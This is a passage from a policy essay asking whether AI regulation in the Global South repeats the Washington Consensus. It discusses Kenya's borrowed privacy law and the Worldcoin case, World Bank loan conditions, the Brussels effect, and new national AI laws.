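The original Washington Consensus is much closer to ITIF's programme than to the AI Act. Williamson and ITIF both favour fewer barriers to new firms, although his exemption for safety rules would leave many of the AI Act's high-risk duties in place. The lesson for AI therefore depends on what a person thinks went wrong the first time. Someone who blames deregulation in countries without strong institutions should be wary of ITIF's advice. Someone who blames rules made elsewhere should be wary of the AI Act and, to a lesser extent, of ITIF, which offers the data rules of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum as a "blueprint" for the Global South. Those rules are voluntary and leave members room to differ, but an African government that adopted them would still be using a design made elsewhere.

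Some objections to a single template come from outside these camps. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) warned that supposedly universal principles, such as "trustworthy" or "human-centered" AI, contain assumptions from richer countries. Researchers at Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy (2025) analysed 327 policy documents and press releases and concluded that countries can pursue the same goal by different means. To make AI fair, for example, countries in the Asia-Pacific use regulatory sandboxes, where companies test products under supervision, while the African Union seeks more representative datasets. This resembles Rodrik's distinction between principles and policies. But policy documents and press releases can only show which tools governments have chosen, not which of them work.

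### Rules without regulators

Most of the AI regulation that the Global South has adopted is not binding, though both camps write as if it had already imported a great deal. Where countries had an active framework in a policy area, the *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026) found that it was non-binding in 78 percent of cases in the Global South, compared with 42 percent in the Global North. Between the index's 2024 and 2026 editions, protections became more enforceable in 76 cases, only nine of them in the Global South. For now this weakens the overregulation argument about AI, because a non-binding strategy costs companies very little. The evidence fits the complaint about mimicry better, though a soft framework can also be a sensible first step for a government still deciding what to require.

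Chowdhury and Das, both former civil servants from Bangladesh, describe what this looks like from inside a ministry. Bangladesh's policy, released in early 2026, proposes seven regulatory bodies, mandatory impact assessments and an oversight committee with quasi-judicial powers. The country's major government databases can't exchange information. The proposed data authority will probably start with about a dozen officials on loan from elsewhere in government, most with no background in machine learning.

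The other countries in the article have similar gaps. Indonesia's 2020 strategy called for an AI ethics council that still does not exist. Ghana launched a strategy in October 2023, but its cabinet did not approve it until February 2026, and the Responsible AI Office it promised does not exist either. Rwanda estimated that its policy would cost $76.5 million over five years and had raised $1.2 million as of 2023, though the comparison is somewhat unfair because Rwanda approved the policy that year. The article's title is also misleading, because most of its examples are policies and strategies, which create no legal duties to enforce. But the article is right that a plan for seven regulators achieves little if a country lacks the staff for one.

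They think unregulated AI is already doing harm, for instance through biased credit decisions and police use of facial recognition without legal authority, so they do not advise these countries to wait. They would start with one well-funded regulator and rules for two or three sectors, train civil servants before agencies deploy AI, and get government databases working together. This programme is smaller than the AI Act but would require more enforcement than most of these countries have now.

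The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* similarly advises that there is no single best practice for regulating AI and warns against isomorphic mimicry (copying the form of an institution without its function). Its survey of 53 economies found data protection rules that were sound on paper but weakly enforced. Data protection is probably the best available guide to how copied AI laws will fare, because many countries adopted GDPR-style laws years before the AI Act existed. The comparison is imperfect because a regulator that can check a company's privacy practices may not be able to test an AI model.

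### Kenya's borrowed privacy law

Kenya passed its Data Protection Act in 2019, a year after the GDPR took effect. According to ITIF, Kenya borrowed heavily from the European law even though the African Union had its own data protection treaty, the Malabo Convention. The African alternative was weaker than this suggests, because the convention did not enter into force until 2023. ITIF also says that the EU supported the Kenyan bill and later held it up as a model.

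The Kenyan Act follows the GDPR in its main structure. Companies need a legal ground, such as consent, to use personal data, and they must assess the impact of risky projects in advance. People can see and correct the data held about them, and a data commissioner enforces the rules. But the maximum fines are much lower. Kenya's commissioner can impose at most 5 million shillings (roughly $39,000) or 1 percent of turnover, whichever is lower, whereas fines under the GDPR can reach €20 million or 4 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Kenya also added a power for a minister to order that certain data stay on servers in the country. The GDPR restricts transfers abroad but does not require local storage, although ITIF lists data localization among the harmful provisions that came from the GDPR.

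Enforcement has been underfunded from the start. The regulator's plan for 2022–2025 showed a resource gap of 76 percent, so it had about a quarter of what it needed.

Its best-known case concerns Worldcoin, a cryptocurrency project co-founded by OpenAI's Sam Altman, which gave people tokens in exchange for scans of their irises. In May 2023 the data commissioner told the company behind it to stop collecting this data in Kenya. Scanning continued that summer, with long queues in Nairobi, until the interior ministry suspended the project in August. The Katiba Institute, a Kenyan constitutional rights group, challenged the project in the High Court. In May 2025 the court ruled that Worldcoin had collected the data without an adequate impact assessment, and that people's consent was invalid because the tokens had induced them to agree. It ordered Worldcoin to delete the data.

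The regulator could not stop a determined foreign company on its own, as people who worry about mimicry would predict. Yet the court enforced duties of consent and impact assessment that Kenya had taken from Europe. An organized campaign group and an independent court could use the Act despite its weak regulator, which makes it hard to dismiss as an empty copy. Copied laws may also work better in countries with strong courts than the state of their regulators would suggest.

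ITIF concludes that the Act damaged a thriving technology sector. It points to more than $1 billion of investment in technology start-ups from 2012 to 2018, under Kenya's earlier, more relaxed approach, but gives no comparable figure for the years after 2019. It also notes that in 2022, three years into the new law, Kenya had more digital farming services than any other African country. ITIF's better argument is that Kenya took on the burdens of a European-style law without gaining the easier access to European data that might have justified them. When the report came out, the EU had not granted Kenya an adequacy decision, its formal finding that a country protects data well enough for personal data to flow there freely from Europe.

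The case for the Act rests largely on Worldcoin. People who want stronger regulation also worry about the law's limits, because a privacy law modelled on Europe's does little about wages. Just Security reports that Kenyan data labellers, who prepare the examples that AI systems learn from, earn between $1.32 and $2 an hour and have petitioned parliament over their working conditions.

Nobody has compared Kenya with a similar country that chose a different kind of law, so the cost to start-ups is still a guess. Everyone agrees that the regulator lacks money, but that could justify either asking less of it, as ITIF wants, or funding it properly and raising the maximum fine, which is currently too small to matter much to a company of Worldcoin's size.

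## Are AI rules imposed on poorer countries as loan conditions were?

The EU supported Kenya's privacy bill and presented the law as a model, but Kenya could have written a different one. A government that wanted a structural adjustment loan had less choice, at least formally. Outsiders can now influence a country's AI rules in several ways, some much harder to refuse than others.

### Loans with digital conditions

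The World Bank still makes loans that depend on prior actions, now as budget support, which goes straight into a government's budget. The *World Bank Development Policy Operations — Prior Actions Database* (2026), compiled from the Bank's records, contains 11,628 prior actions for the fiscal years 2004 to 2024, or about 550 a year. About a third concern central government agencies, a category that mostly covers budgets and macroeconomic policy.

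Some loan conditions now concern digital law. In June 2026 the World Bank said it ties data protection laws, cybersecurity frameworks and "AI governance architecture" directly to budget support agreements. It also plans to write cybersecurity and data protection requirements into the agreements countries sign for digital financing, and it wants other development banks to assess these risks in the same way. If they all did, a government that disliked the requirements would have fewer lenders to turn to.

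The Bank's reason is that passing the law before building a digital system costs less than adding protections afterwards. Stiglitz would probably agree about the order, but he doubted that a lender could monitor regulation through loan conditions, and the Bank offers little evidence that it can. It calls the method an effective way to achieve "durable" change and cites Cameroon's Civil Registration Law of 2024, which was a prior action for one of its loans. That law covers digital registration and identity checks, not AI, and it is too recent to show whether the change will last.

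No known loan requires an AI law or an AI strategy as a condition. This is weak evidence that none exists, because the required reforms, called prior actions, are spread across hundreds of separate agreements, and the database stops in 2024, before most of today's AI laws. The closest known case is a $250 million policy loan to Chile that the Inter-American Development Bank (IDB) approved in June 2025, according to its *Digital Transformation and Sustainable Growth Program II*. The IDB announced that the reforms behind the loan include approval of a National Data Centers Plan. The plan covers infrastructure and does not regulate AI.

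The Philippines also had to complete digital reforms before the World Bank approved a $750 million loan in November 2024, as the Manila Bulletin's *Philippines to accelerate digital shift with new World Bank loan* (2024) reported. According to the World Bank (2024), the loan was meant in part to lower barriers to entry and investment, which Williamson's list also aimed to do under deregulation and foreign direct investment.

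Kenya's experience in 2026 gives an idea of what a government risks by refusing a lender's conditions. In April it risked missing out on a budget support loan for a second financial year because it had not completed three prior actions, on welfare payments, sustainability-linked bonds and tree cover, according to Mwanaspoti's *World Bank’s three hurdles block Sh96bn Kenya loan*. At the end of June the World Bank (2026) announced $750 million for what it called a "country-led" reform programme, much as its 1980 agreement with Turkey had presented the borrower as the author of the programme. None of the three conditions involved AI, but a finance minister who needs that much money would probably accept an AI rule too if the lender asked for one.

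### Access to markets

The EU can influence other countries without lending them money. Its rules spread abroad when other states copy them or when companies apply them worldwide, which is known as the Brussels effect. *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* (Crum, 2025) explains that companies apply EU rules worldwide when they can't easily give up the European market and a separate version for Europe would cost more than using the European standard everywhere. Other governments then have nothing to refuse, because the company makes the decision.

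Governments had their own reason to copy European privacy law. Companies face extra legal work to receive personal data from Europe unless the EU has issued an adequacy decision, which recognizes that their country protects such data adequately. This is a burden, but a much smaller one than losing a loan during a debt crisis.

Countries get no equivalent reward for copying the AI Act. The Act's obligations apply to organizations inside and outside the EU if people use the AI system in the EU, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Comparative table* (2025). A Ghanaian firm that sells hiring software in Germany must therefore meet the same European requirements whether or not Ghana has copied the Act. So a government that declines to copy it loses little access to the European market.

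Crum expects the Act to spread less than the GDPR for other reasons. The GDPR dealt with familiar harms, but nobody is sure what risks AI will bring, and much of the Act sets procedures and leaves the substance open. He thinks governments will watch each other's experiments and copy selectively. He also argues that a few giant companies may not dominate AI as they dominate the internet. That argument looks weaker now, since the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* finds the leading companies concentrated in a few economies. Companies of that size are the most likely to find a single worldwide standard convenient.

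Trade agreements can push in the opposite direction. According to the same World Bank report, they increasingly restrict governments' ability to demand a company's source code or algorithms, which can prevent a regulator from auditing an AI system. A country that accepts such a clause to secure a trade deal may give up a power before it has the staff to use it. These clauses are closer to the original Washington Consensus than the AI Act is, because they are binding, come as part of a larger bargain and reduce what the state may do. The Bank advises negotiators to insist on exceptions for law enforcement and public procurement.

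### Chips, clubs and advice

Few economies can build advanced AI hardware or models, so most governments must get them from abroad. The American AI Exports Program, which Donald Trump ordered in July 2025, promotes packages of American chips, models and applications to foreign buyers. Pax Silica, a US-led declaration of December 2025, concerns supply chains for chips and minerals. The World Bank found that the declaration's signatories have strong defence, economic and trade ties with the United States.

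Neither initiative is a model AI law. The pressure would come later, if a country built its public services on one supplier's technology and then wanted rules the supplier opposed. Going without advanced AI could harm a country more than going without a trade deal, but Chinese companies offer an alternative, including models that anyone can download.

In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China presents as a way to share the benefits of AI with the Global South. A government can decline to join with little direct penalty, though one that depends on Chinese loans or equipment may hesitate to do so.

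Donors offer poorer countries help with drafting AI policy. Germany's development agency and The Future Society, a nonprofit, assisted Rwanda with its AI policy. In Kenya, a 2025 grant supports governance frameworks for responsible AI, according to the Korea Green Growth Trust Fund's *Enhancing Data Sharing and Use for Scalable AI Solutions in Kenya*. Choi (2026), in *Small AI to Big AI*, describes how a World Bank centre translates Korea's policy lessons for poorer countries, although Korea's policy centres on "Big AI" and the Bank recommends "Small AI" to its clients. Governments can refuse this help, but a ministry with few specialists will find that difficult. Whoever writes the first draft may shape the final text more than a lender could.

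The weakest pressure comes from voluntary principles, such as UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of AI and the OECD's AI Principles, because nobody punishes a government for ignoring them. Technical standards also begin as voluntary documents, but the World Bank wants governments to write the important ones into law. Only a third of the members of the main international committee on AI standards come from developing countries, so a country could be enforcing definitions of "fairness" or "risk" that it did not help write.

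### Has one law spread?

If outsiders were imposing a single template, the laws should look alike. The World Bank counted six economies outside the EU that had AI laws covering all sectors by August 2026. Japan, Kazakhstan, South Korea, Taiwan and Vietnam enacted theirs in 2025, and Uzbekistan in 2026. Legislators in Argentina, Brazil, Chile and Nigeria were debating such laws. Six is probably a minimum, because the count leaves out Peru's 2023 law and other parliaments may have acted since August.

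Japan, South Korea and Taiwan are rich, so only half of the six belong to the Global South. None of the six is in Africa. Uzbekistan fits poorly with the idea that lenders force these laws on weak states, because Khodjaev watched it resist the lenders' timetables in the 1990s.

The laws differ a good deal. Japan's has no penalties and relies on publicly naming companies and on existing sector-specific laws. Kazakhstan, South Korea and Vietnam sort AI by risk, as the EU does. But South Korea bans no uses outright, and Kazakhstan also classifies systems by autonomy, with extra duties for those that act with little human control.

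South Korea's law also shows how hard it is to say what counts as a copy. The World Bank describes the law's duties for high-risk sectors as similar to the EU's. Anda Bologa of CEPA, a Washington think tank, considers the law much lighter. Korean developers file a risk review with a ministry, and outside certification is optional. Fines are capped at 30 million won (about €21,000), whereas the EU can fine companies up to 7 percent of worldwide turnover. Both descriptions can be true, since a law may borrow the EU's categories but leave out most of the procedures and penalties attached to them.

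Bologa concluded that the AI Act was inspiring few other countries, because it is complicated and makes companies pay for checks before they can sell anything. That judgement is now partly out of date, because Kazakhstan and Vietnam have since passed laws with risk tiers, and the IPU's *Parliamentary actions AI policy* (2026) finds European influence on legislation in Morocco, Peru and Türkiye. Still, these countries have mostly adopted Europe's practice of sorting AI by risk, while their bans, checks and penalties vary.

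This variation doesn't settle whether the rules are imposed, because structural adjustment loans also differed in their details, and critics still recognized a common programme behind them. The stronger evidence against imposition is that Japan and South Korea rewrote the European design to suit their own industrial policies without any apparent penalty, though it is less certain that Malawi could do the same.

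### Where the comparison breaks down

In the debt crisis, the IMF and the commercial banks acted as a bloc towards Mexico, but no such bloc exists for AI. The EU promotes binding rules, while the head of the US delegation at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026 said that the US "totally" rejects global governance of AI, as Dawn reported. Governments can sometimes use this rivalry. *Pragmatic pluralism* (Turobov, Coyle and Harding, 2025) describes how the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) works with American, Chinese and Indian initiatives at the same time so that no single power dominates. A small country that needs one supplier's chips is less able to do this than a bloc of large economies.

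AI templates also mostly add rules, whereas the Washington Consensus, in both senses, mostly removed them. Abolishing a tariff brings in cheaper imports whether or not the state is competent, but a copied rule on biased credit scoring does very little until somebody enforces it. A badly chosen AI law is therefore more likely to leave people unprotected and give honest firms extra paperwork than to cause a recession. The old warning applies more directly to the exceptions, which are clauses and loans that reduce state control, such as source-code protections.

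The effects of AI also cross borders more readily than those of many 1980s reforms, which is the main reason to want common rules. Financial crises spread from country to country, but the price of petrol in Mexico mostly affected Mexico. A company can train an AI system in one country on data from a second and sell it in a hundred others.

### The case for common rules

National choice, which critics of templates often treat as the safe option, may leave a small country with no influence over the companies that matter. In 2025 a Nigerian tribunal upheld a $220 million fine against Meta for breaking consumer, data protection and privacy laws, and Meta said that it might leave the country. Nigeria has the largest population in Africa, so Meta could even more easily threaten to leave a small country such as Togo. The threat would be far less credible if most of the continent enforced the same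 rules, because Meta would have to give up all of those markets at once.

Even a rich country can struggle to enforce its rules against a foreign company on its own. Italy's data protection regulator fined Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company, €20 million for unlawfully processing Italians' data. According to the World Bank, nobody has enforced the fine and the company has not deleted the data. The Australian and British regulators investigated Clearview jointly. Poorer countries may need such cooperation more, because their regulators have less money. The Bank found that 43 percent of data protection authorities in low-income countries strongly disagreed that their budgets were sufficient, compared with 15 percent in high-income countries.

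Common rules could make that money go further. A regulator that can't afford to run its own safety test could accept one from a neighbouring country. Companies would also have less reason to skip small markets if one set of documents worked in several of them. Shared minimum standards would make it harder for investors to play governments off against each other. The Bank warns of a race to the bottom, in which countries remove safeguards to attract foreign investment.

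Some calls for international AI rules come from outside the rich countries. The Digital Cooperation Organization's *Policy Tracker* describes a recent statement, backed mainly by small and mid-sized economies, in favour of international oversight of the most advanced AI. Its supporters want states to meet when AI capabilities cross agreed thresholds. The United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India did not join. This is almost the reverse of the 1980s, because here the weaker states are the ones that want common rules.

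The difficulty is that many countries have no part in writing AI rules. The World Bank cites a UN analysis of seven international AI initiatives from outside the UN system. Seven countries, all of them rich, had joined every initiative, and 118 countries had joined none. The resulting rules might be sensible, but the countries left out could fairly make Stewart's complaint to Williamson, that a few powers had written policy for everyone else.

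The Bank therefore proposes a common minimum of human rights protection, with national differences above it. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI works roughly this way. It binds member countries to keep AI compatible with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but each decides how to change its own laws. Mexico, Peru and Uruguay have signed. According to Bologa, Switzerland decided against copying the AI Act and plans to apply the convention through small changes to existing laws. A poorer country could do the same, although the convention would not by itself fund its regulator.

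### Different rules for the same purpose

Turobov and colleagues at the Bennett School put more emphasis on national and regional choice. They studied 327 documents from 2015 to 2024, of which 99 came from the African Union, 85 from ASEAN, 72 from Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) and 71 from the G20. A language model sorted the texts by theme, and the researchers checked the quotations by hand and mapped the connections. All four organizations gave priority to the same ten themes, including education, work, climate and gender equality, but they chose different tools.

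The paper uses the term "functional equivalence" for the idea that different institutions can achieve similar results. The EU tries to reduce bias through legal compliance, while ASEAN relies on voluntary standards and on telling users when they are dealing with AI. If both work, the EU has no reason to insist that Indonesia pass a European-style law. The two could cooperate without identical laws, and Indonesia could choose tools that its officials know how to use. This would answer the complaint about uniformity better than either a single global law or complete national freedom.

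The evidence supports a weaker claim. Turobov and colleagues write that "accountability outcomes converge", which policy documents alone can't establish. One of their examples also fits that claim poorly. The African Union wants control over African data, while APEC wants data to cross borders freely. Each position may suit its region, as they argue, but the aims compete, and no choice of tools will make them equivalent. The paper also credits the "global majority" with 62 percent of the world's GDP, but that is the share of APEC, which includes the United States, Japan and Australia.

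Functional equivalence also requires someone to decide which laws are equivalent. The EU's adequacy decisions already apply this principle to privacy law, since another country's law must offer essentially equivalent protection but need not have the same wording. The European Commission makes these decisions, so a country can write its own law but still depends on the Commission for approval. African or Southeast Asian regulators could instead agree to recognize each other's assessments, but they would need enough trained staff to trust one another's work, and many don't have that yet.
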